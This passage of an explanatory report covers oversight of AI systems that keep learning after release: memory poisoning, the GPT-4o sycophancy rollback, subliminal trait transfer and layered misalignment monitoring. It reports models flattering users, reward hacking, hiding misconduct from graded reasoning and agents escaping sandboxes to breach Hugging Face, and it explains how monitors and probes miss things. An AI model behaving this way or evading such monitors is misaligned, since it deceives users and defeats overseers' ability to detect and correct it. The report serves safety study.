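where $M_t$ is the memory after the update. This would stop an agent from recording that the bank charges no transfer fees if the core facts include a £5 charge. It could easily let the refund rule through, because a bank can charge a fee and still refund it. The gate would catch the rule only if someone had already added a core fact about who qualifies for refunds.

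Lam and colleagues warn that the check may also reject legitimate changes that contradict what the memory already holds, such as a customer's new address. They leave open how to tell a real update from an error. Checking each write also takes time, which could slow the agent's responses.

When the agent reads, the framework filters out records that the user may not see and records that have become stale. A record's freshness is

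$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last used the record successfully, $\eta$ sets how quickly freshness falls, and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the decline. Take $\eta = 30$ days, $\kappa = 1$ and a minimum freshness of 0.5. An unused record then drops out after about 21 days. But if the agent applies the bad refund rule every week, its freshness never falls below 0.79. Popular mistakes would stay while a correct rule for a rare emergency expired. Facts with a known end date, like the waiver, need a fixed expiry date as well.

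The framework's other main idea is to keep a permanent log of raw observations beside the working memory. Repeated summarising can change a memory's meaning, as when "likes mild spicy food" becomes "loves very spicy food". If each update adds at most $\epsilon$ of error, the error after $T$ updates can reach $T\epsilon$. Correcting the memory against the log every $N$ updates limits the new error to about $N\epsilon$, plus whatever the correction fails to remove. For example, with an error of 0.001 per update, 500 updates could add 0.5, but correcting after every 20 would limit the new error to 0.02, assuming the correction works well. Correction only keeps the memory faithful to the log, so it doesn't help if the log itself contains a false statement.

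Lam and colleagues present the framework as a conceptual design and report no experiments. Evidence for the other controls is uneven too:

| Control | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Hold writes until the task is over | Tablan and colleagues used it in their banking tests but did not report its separate effect |
| Tell the agent that memories are only references | Shao and colleagues found that it helped but did not restore the original level of safety |
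| Reject contradictions with core facts, expire stale records and correct memory against a log | Lam and colleagues propose tests but have not run them |
| Store each memory with its scope, and ask before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action | Liang and colleagues propose both but have not tested them |

Asking the user before irreversible actions looks like the most valuable of the untested controls. Agents misused even accurate transcripts, so a perfect write gate would not have prevented all of the harm. If the payment software itself requires confirmation, a "just proceed" note in the agent's memory can't remove that requirement. However, some users will have to keep confirming things they had hoped to stop confirming.

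### Why deleting a memory may not undo it

Suppose the refund rule gets past the gate in March. In April, the memory system combines it with two sound lessons into a summary: "The bank settles fee complaints quickly, usually with a refund." In May, the assistant reads the rule, refunds another customer and records that the refund worked. In June, an auditor finds and deletes the original rule. The summary and the record of success remain, and either could lead to more refunds.

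The two leftovers need different repairs. The system should rebuild the summary from the two sound lessons, which is possible only if it recorded all three sources. The record of success is harder to find because its text may not mention the rule. The rule influenced that record through an action, the refund, so links between documents aren't enough to connect them. The system also needs a log of which memories the assistant had read before it made the refund.

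Automatic tidying makes it harder to undo a bad rule. If a new memory has the same meaning as an existing one, Spark merges it into the existing one and counts it as supporting evidence. Spark also derives new memories from groups of related ones. Both features keep the store compact, but evidence from conversations in which the agent was already following the bad rule isn't independent support. The system would need to subtract that evidence when someone withdraws the rule.

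Rebuilding the memory from a raw log has a similar problem. The log accurately records that the assistant gave refunds and customers were pleased, so summarising it again could produce the same rule. To prevent this, the auditor has to mark those conversations as consequences of a mistake. Restoring a complete copy of the memory from before March is simpler but discards every useful lesson since then, and neither method recovers the money already refunded.

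None of these experiments tested whether deleting a memory also removes the effects of later memories derived from it. Before relying on a particular system, an overseer could plant a harmless false rule in a test copy, let the agent work with it for several weeks of simulated tasks, then delete the rule and check whether the agent stops following it. Searching the store for the deleted sentence would miss both the April summary and the May record.

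## Approving what a system learns from feedback after release

A lesson trained into a model's weights is much harder to undo than one stored as a note, so it is best to examine the lesson before updating the weights. Whether there is time to do so depends on how the system learns.

With periodic retraining, the released model stays the same while its developer collects feedback and other new data. The developer then trains a new version and can test it before anyone uses it. With continual learning, the model's weights change while people are using it, so they may get answers from a version that nobody has tested.

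### What deployed systems do

Developers appear to retrain the leading chatbots periodically. A columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, wrote in 2026 that nothing a released model encounters changes its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch, each involving new training followed by tests. These are general descriptions of well-known models, and they don't rule out smaller products that learn continuously.

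In some research designs, only part of the system keeps learning. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design runs a small memory module beside a larger model. The module changes its weights whenever something surprising happens, while the larger model stays frozen. In principle, an overseer could reset the module without losing anything else.

The *Mint* columnist expects AI companies to eventually release models that keep learning, and guesses that safety concerns are holding them back. Rules that single out models by size or training compute would then work less well, because a small model could become very capable in one field through use. For example, a law firm's model might become excellent at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit.

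The columnist proposes dividing liability as the law does for electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the customer's meter. The developer would have to build safeguards that survive later learning, and the organisation using the model would be strictly liable for the rest. This is reasonable for the choice of training documents, which the law firm controls. But the firm probably couldn't tell whether a month of learning had weakened the safeguards unless the developer also supplied tests and a way to return to an earlier version.

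*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, recommends making most changes outside the model's weights. Developers would first put new facts in a searchable database or memory, then train the model only on what proves stable. For example, a hospital could add a journal's retraction notice to its assistant's database the day it appears. If the assistant often fails to check for retractions, the developer could train the next version to do so.

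### Models that write their own training notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT gave a model some control over its own weight updates. Their system, SEAL, works like this when it learns from a text:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several versions of a "self-edit", which here is a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. For each version, a program fine-tunes a separate LoRA module on the result.
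3. Each updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after learning from different material.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
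| Passage and the model's notes, before it practised writing them | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. After practice, the model's own notes were at least as useful as notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its training settings and ways of varying the examples for eight visual puzzles. It made five of these choices, called self-edits, for each puzzle, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before practice. This figure is the share of self-edits that succeeded, although the *Mint* column reports it as the model solving over 70% of the puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

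SEAL gives the model less control over what it learns from than its name suggests, because people chose the passages and wrote the questions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but in SEAL the model produces only training data and settings for a fixed update method.

For passages that come without questions, Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. Those questions would not be an independent check on its notes. A model that misread a passage could put the same mistake in both its notes and its questions, and still get a perfect score.

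Even good questions measure only whether the model absorbed the passage. A hospital assistant trained this way would learn a retracted paper as readily as a sound one. Its accuracy on earlier passages would probably also decline, as happened gradually when Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another. SEAL takes 30–45 seconds to train and test each self-edit, which is slow for reinforcement learning. But it already tests every update, so a developer could add checks for forgetting and unsafe answers at that step.

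### An approval procedure

With periodic retraining, a developer can divide approval into five steps and give each one to a named person or team.

| Step | Who decides | What should stop the process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit data | A data manager whose targets don't depend on the model's popularity | Unknown origin, no permission to use the data, or signs of coordinated ratings |
| Train a candidate | The training team, using data and reward signals agreed beforehand | An unplanned change to either |
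| Compare it with the current version | Evaluators who did not train it | A failed test, or a change that expert testers notice but can't explain |
| Release in stages | A release manager, with a veto for the evaluators | Harm above a preset limit in the current group of users |
| Watch and roll back | Whoever is on duty, without waiting for a meeting | Crossing a preset limit, which brings back the previous version |

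The comparison needs more than an average score. Abbas and colleagues propose measuring how often two consecutive versions treat the same request differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request from the expected mix $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 requests. The new version correctly answers 20 harmless questions that the old one refused, but it also answers 20 urgent questions that it should have passed to a nurse. The number of correct decisions is unchanged, but $D$ is 0.04, and the evaluators know which 40 cases to read. The measure doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer, so the evaluators also have to score the answers.

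The size of each release stage determines which problems it can reveal. If a fault affects a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of at least one case in $n$ independent conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including a case, and a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears, which is difficult if users like it.

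### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI writes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes, including ones to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

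A simplified calculation shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. Let the reward for an answer be

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u$$

where $q$ is its quality, $u$ is users' approval and $w$ is the weight on approval. A candid answer has $q=0.8$ and $u=0.6$, and a flattering one has $q=0.6$ and $u=0.9$. Two proposed changes would each add 0.25 to $w$, which starts at zero. With either change alone, the candid answer wins by 0.75 to 0.675. With both, $w$ is 0.5 and the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer has to test the combined model even after testing every part.

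OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. The company released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

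The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. At least one test should therefore use a measure that was not used in training, such as whether the model corrects a user who is confidently wrong.

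OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had that version, it could undo the release before it understood the cause.

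The cause is not fully established. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it is clear enough that the approval process failed. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier.

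### Data that looks harmless

After a rollback, the developer still has the conversations and ratings from the withdrawn version. Research on subliminal learning suggests that discarding the flattering answers and keeping, say, the correct mathematics may not be enough to stop a new version trained on that data from learning to flatter.

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with that trait. The effect occurs in distillation, where developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

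1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal or person, which made it the teacher.
2. They had it continue 30,000 short sequences of numbers.
3. They removed badly formatted answers and anything that wasn't a number, then kept 10,000 answers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers.
5. They asked this student about its favourites without mentioning the teacher's.

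The researchers trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that had been instructed to admire Donald Trump, and a control student on numbers from a model without that instruction. With Qwen2.5-7B, the first student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

Reading the numbers would not have revealed this effect in advance. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the most common numbers in the data from a teacher model with a preference for pandas were the same as in the control data. A simple classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Yet training on such numbers also changed other behaviour. Qwen normally refused 20–25% of the questions about politicians, but students of teachers that favoured a particular politician refused fewer.

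The effect varied by animal, type of data and model. Numbers from teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Chess moves generally passed on preferences more weakly than numbers did. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

An important condition is that the teacher and student start from the same base model. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect did not appear when they came from different ones. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, let training move the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some text change with its weights. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

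$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student and teacher start from different models, the same weights have different functions in each, and the calculation no longer applies.

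*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general theorem by Cloud and colleagues to the same effect. The theorem doesn't fully explain the number experiment, in which the teacher got its preference from an instruction and had the same weights as the student at the start. A small step towards the teacher also doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour.

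In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning also depends on the rank of the LoRA module, which determines how many weights it adds. In one test, Qwen named the wolf 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. The title may be an overstatement, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models whose fine-tuning method is not public.

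The effect also depended on the standing instructions. At rank 32, the share of answers naming the wolf fell from 50% to 13% when Nief and colleagues removed the instructions used in training, compared with 9% for the original model. An evaluator who tests a candidate with different instructions from the product's could therefore miss a trait that users would see.

Rewriting the data does not reliably remove hidden traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such traits survived faithful paraphrasing. Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They use the suspect teacher to generate several different datasets, fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and compare the changes in its weights. A trait present in all the teacher's data should change the weights in a similar way each time, while the changes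 from learning skills such as coding should vary with the task.

Their estimate of the trait's direction in the weights is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how the changes vary. If directions vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance. Take three datasets that change a trait direction by 1.1, 1.1 and 0.8, and a skill direction by 2, 10 and 6. The skill has the larger average, 6 compared with 1. But its variance is about 10.7, compared with 0.02 for the trait, so the method gives the trait a score of 50 and the skill about 0.56.

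The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts talking about. In the experiments, this revealed animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for. Removing the direction suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure. It may also miss a trait that varies from task to task or that helps with the tasks.

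The shared-base condition often holds when a system learns from its own conversations, because the old version that wrote the answers and the candidate that learns from them usually come from the same base model. No one has shown that sycophancy would spread through harmless-looking ChatGPT conversations, but it still makes sense to record which version wrote each training example, leave out everything from a withdrawn version, and test the trained candidate as well as its data.

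### Legal rules for systems that change

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any of these feedback loops that remain. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions.

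A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, also from the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

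These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, such as medical devices. The regulation also amended Article 43. The Commission notes that the text on its website doesn't include the amendments yet, so providers should check the current wording.

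For many updates, it is unclear whether the change counts as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, considers a retailer that retrains its hiring software on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data is the same kind as before, but the software may now treat some groups differently. Whether this change is substantial depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly, which lets them avoid new assessments but weakens the check. General-purpose chatbots usually have no such assessment to compare an update with, so these rules would have been a poor fit for the GPT-4o update.

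Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device for review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

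### A worked change plan

In another CERRE example, a program estimates a patient's risk of death or a major complication within 30 days of an operation. Other programs use this estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. CERRE considers a planned update to the first program unlikely to count as a substantial modification by itself, but the update could give the other programs estimates outside the range their makers tested them on.

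A change plan for the risk program could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted change | Retraining every six months on new records of the same kind, from adults at the same hospitals, with no new inputs or uses |
| Test | The current and new versions score the same 2,000 past patients, 200 of whom had a major complication |
| Threshold | The new version flags at least 90% of the 200, no age group loses more than 5 percentage points, and the share of all patients flagged stays between 17% and 23% |
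| Release | A month in which only evaluators see the new scores, then one hospital, then the others |
| Rollback | The duty manager restores the old version if the flagged share leaves its range for a week, or if the program flagged fewer than 75% of the complications over three months |

The limits on the flagged share protect the programs that depend on the score. If an update has to exceed those limits, the makers of these programs need to retest their programs first.

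The test patients should come from before the hospital began using the program, because its warnings change the outcomes it learns from. For example, 100 patients might each have a 20% risk of complications under usual care. The program flags them, they receive extra monitoring, and only ten have complications. A new version trained on these records would learn that such patients have a 10% risk. If it flags only patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, the next 100 such patients would get usual care, and about 20 would have complications. Article 15 addresses this kind of feedback loop. The developer can limit it by recording the care each patient received and keeping older records in the training data.

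Suppose the current version flags 180 of the 200 test patients with complications and the new version flags 186, raising the overall result from 90% to 93%. Among the 30 patients under 50, however, the number flagged falls from 27 to 24, or from 90% to 80%. The new version fails the age-group test, so the release stops. A difference of three patients could be chance, so the developer may collect more cases and run the test again, but it may not relax the threshold after seeing the result.

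The rollback limit is lower than the test threshold because successful warnings prevent some of the complications the hospital would otherwise count. If extra monitoring halves the risk for flagged patients, a program that would have flagged 90 out of 100 complications will appear to have flagged 45 out of 55, or 82%. Under the same assumption, the 75% limit corresponds to about 86% on the original test.

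Restoring the old version corrects only future scores. The hospital also has to rescore patients still in its care and tell doctors which patients' risk categories have changed.

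## Monitoring learning and using human attention well

An overseer can roll back a bad update or delete a harmful note only after someone notices it. A busy agent can take thousands of actions a day, far more than people can read. Monitors, which can be people, programs or models, examine this activity and raise alerts. The overseer has to decide what the monitors should examine and which cases are worth a person's time.

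### What an overseer can watch

Suppose the hospital assistant starts telling doctors that the drug from the retracted paper is safe in pregnancy. Six kinds of evidence could help explain where it learned this:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | Which documents the system could have learned from | Which ones it did learn from, and what it inferred from them |
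| Tool calls | What the agent searched for, opened and changed | Whether what it read will affect later answers |
| Written reasoning | Facts and aims that the model writes down before it answers | Anything that affects the answer without appearing in the text |
| Internal activations | Patterns that someone has built a detector for | Patterns nobody has looked for |
| Memory changes | The exact text of a new note | How broadly the agent will apply it |
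| Test results | Whether answers to the test questions have changed | Behaviour outside the test |

The tool log might show that the assistant opened an old copy of the paper in March, and the memory log might show that it saved a note the same day. The overseer could then ask saved copies of the assistant from different months the same question. If the assistant's January copy already gives the wrong answer, the note can't be the original cause.

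Written reasoning is often the easiest evidence to interpret, but only if the model writes down what matters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without mentioning it.

Training can damage monitorability. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may continue the misconduct but learn to leave it out of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading reasoning, but it accidentally did so in some training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic has made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included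 evidence that the accident had not damaged monitorability. OpenAI has also published some of its monitorability tests so other developers can report results on them.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular pattern in them. In early work, Anthropic used simple probes to detect when a prompt would trigger bad behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

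A probe can detect a known pattern, but it can't show what else a model has learned. A probe for reward hacking would probably miss the false claim about the drug, because the assistant could repeat the claim without cheating.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests make it easy to compare versions, but they cover only risks that somebody has already thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Monitoring real work reduces this problem, but it covers only situations that arise.

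### OpenAI's layered monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was monitoring its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Such a review can help prevent a repeat, but it comes too late to interrupt the agent.

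OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how they work:

1. *Activation probes* look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next layer.
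2. *A reviewer model* reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
3. *An investigating agent* examines flagged cases in more detail. It can reconstruct the sequence of events from earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment.
4. *A further automated investigation*, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence.
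5. *People* on the security and training teams typically receive high-priority alerts within 15 minutes of the initial alert. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

OpenAI uses the reviewer model without the probes for its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up context. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks, which suggests that some turns run longer than that.

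Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an earlier form of the expanded system added about 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run the models) that it monitored. Under the rules OpenAI described then, staff were expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

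A quick alert helps only if someone can stop the system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian, describes a central service at OpenAI that must authorize every research workload before a model produces output. The service stops a workload within 35 seconds of the decision to do so. If the service fails, no requests go through until it recovers. At the time of the report, this applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest.

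OpenAI has given alert times for two incidents. In September, a model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Business Today, the training run was still under way at that point. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

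OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

These are the company's own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. Replaying a known incident is also an easier test than detecting a new one, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it strengthened the monitors. The September alert is better evidence because it came during live training, but it is a single catch and does not show how many incidents the monitors missed.

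The July incident also began in evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running, so even perfect monitors would have missed it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company separately test several claims about its monitoring. The first three are that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and can themselves be trusted.

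In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can get access to OpenAI's monitoring systems when their evaluations need it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

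OpenAI's monitors mainly look for misconduct, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a model is learning. If a model tries to manipulate its tests more often as training goes on, training is probably reinforcing that habit. But a model that steadily learns more virology might never trigger an alert.

When a monitor flags an episode during training, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the episode in the training data. This avoids teaching the model to hide misconduct from the monitors. But if the misconduct earned a high reward, the model may still learn to repeat it. To prevent that, the developer has to correct the task or its reward scheme, which is slower than deleting a bad example but addresses the cause.

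NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's external monitoring for customers doesn't routinely send flagged cases to the company's own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and businesses can have alerts sent to their security teams. A hospital that uses such a product therefore needs its own staff to handle the alerts.

### Why most alerts can be false

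When harmful actions are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions in a week, 10 of them harmful. If a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are true is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless actions it flags. Here that gives

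$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

So fewer than one alert in 100 is true.

Suppose a second monitor examines the 1,009 alerts more closely. It forwards 90% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones. The last column assumes a person needs five minutes for each alert.

| Monitoring | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Time to review them |
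| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Both monitors | 8.1 | 20 | 29% | 2.3 hours |

The second monitor reduces review time by 97% but misses about one more harmful action. This can still be a good tradeoff, because reviewers also miss things. If a reviewer faced with 1,009 alerts recognises only half of the true ones, the hospital finds 4 or 5 harmful actions. If the same reviewer recognises 90% of the true ones among 28 alerts, it finds about 7. These recognition rates are invented, but they show why a monitor that catches more harmful actions doesn't always help people find more.

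The second monitor helps this much only if it can recognize the false alerts that fooled the first one. If both monitors are similar models reading the same transcript, they may make similar mistakes. If the second one passed on half of the false alerts instead of 2%, people would still have to review about 500. This is a good reason to give later stages different evidence, such as the network logs in OpenAI's fourth layer.

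Random checks of unflagged activity can show what the first monitor misses, though they are a very inefficient way to catch a particular harmful action. In this example, a 5% sample of the unflagged actions would contain about 4,950, nearly five times the number of alerts, and would have only a 5% chance of including the one harmful action the first monitor missed. But over 100 similar weeks, the samples would include about five of the 100 missed actions. If the later stages recognised them, the overseer would learn what kind of behaviour the first monitor overlooks and roughly how often.

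Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, gives second-hand figures from a real system. Over five months, OpenAI's earlier monitor analysed tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 led to moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert at the highest level. If the total was 20 million, for instance, people had to review one session in 20,000. That workload is manageable, but the figures don't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed.

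### How well people review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue their own goal while following a long stream of the agent's actions and judging each request for approval. After many routine requests, they may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse.

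Research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that even experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so people have little reason to drop them until something goes wrong.

The longer-term worry is loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an idea that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a system does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet still has to take over when the system fails. A pharmacist who approves the assistant's drug summaries for two years without reading any original papers may struggle to spot a retracted one.

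Poor review can also affect what the system learns next. Suppose a tired pharmacist approves a wrong summary, and the developer uses approved summaries to train the next version. That version then learns the mistake as a correct answer. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training reinforces weak oversight.

This position paper relies on studies of several kinds of automation and some self-reports from developers. It makes a convincing case that attention is limited, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts its own staff can handle.

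In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that companies and policymakers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing that the person improves its decisions. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks but rose in tasks that involved creating something.

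Adding AI help improved performance when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A hospital with a very accurate monitor could therefore make worse decisions by letting a less accurate reviewer overrule it freely.

This doesn't mean the hospital should remove the reviewer. A human and an AI system together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the other. Average accuracy also gives little weight to a rare mistake that would kill a patient, which may be what the reviewer is there to prevent. But the hospital should be able to say what the reviewer can see, when they can intervene, and whether their interventions make a difference.

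Wilson and colleagues also distinguish information from control. Someone who receives a daily log of an agent's actions has information, but they have control only if they can change what happens next. Users who correct a model's answers help improve it, but Wilson and colleagues point out that such learning loops aren't designed to provide oversight. A thousand users can correct the assistant's answers about drugs without anyone checking what it learned from the corrections.

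Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build pauses into the software before important decisions and help reviewers regain an overview of what the agent has been doing. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and give them regular practice in the work the agent normally does.

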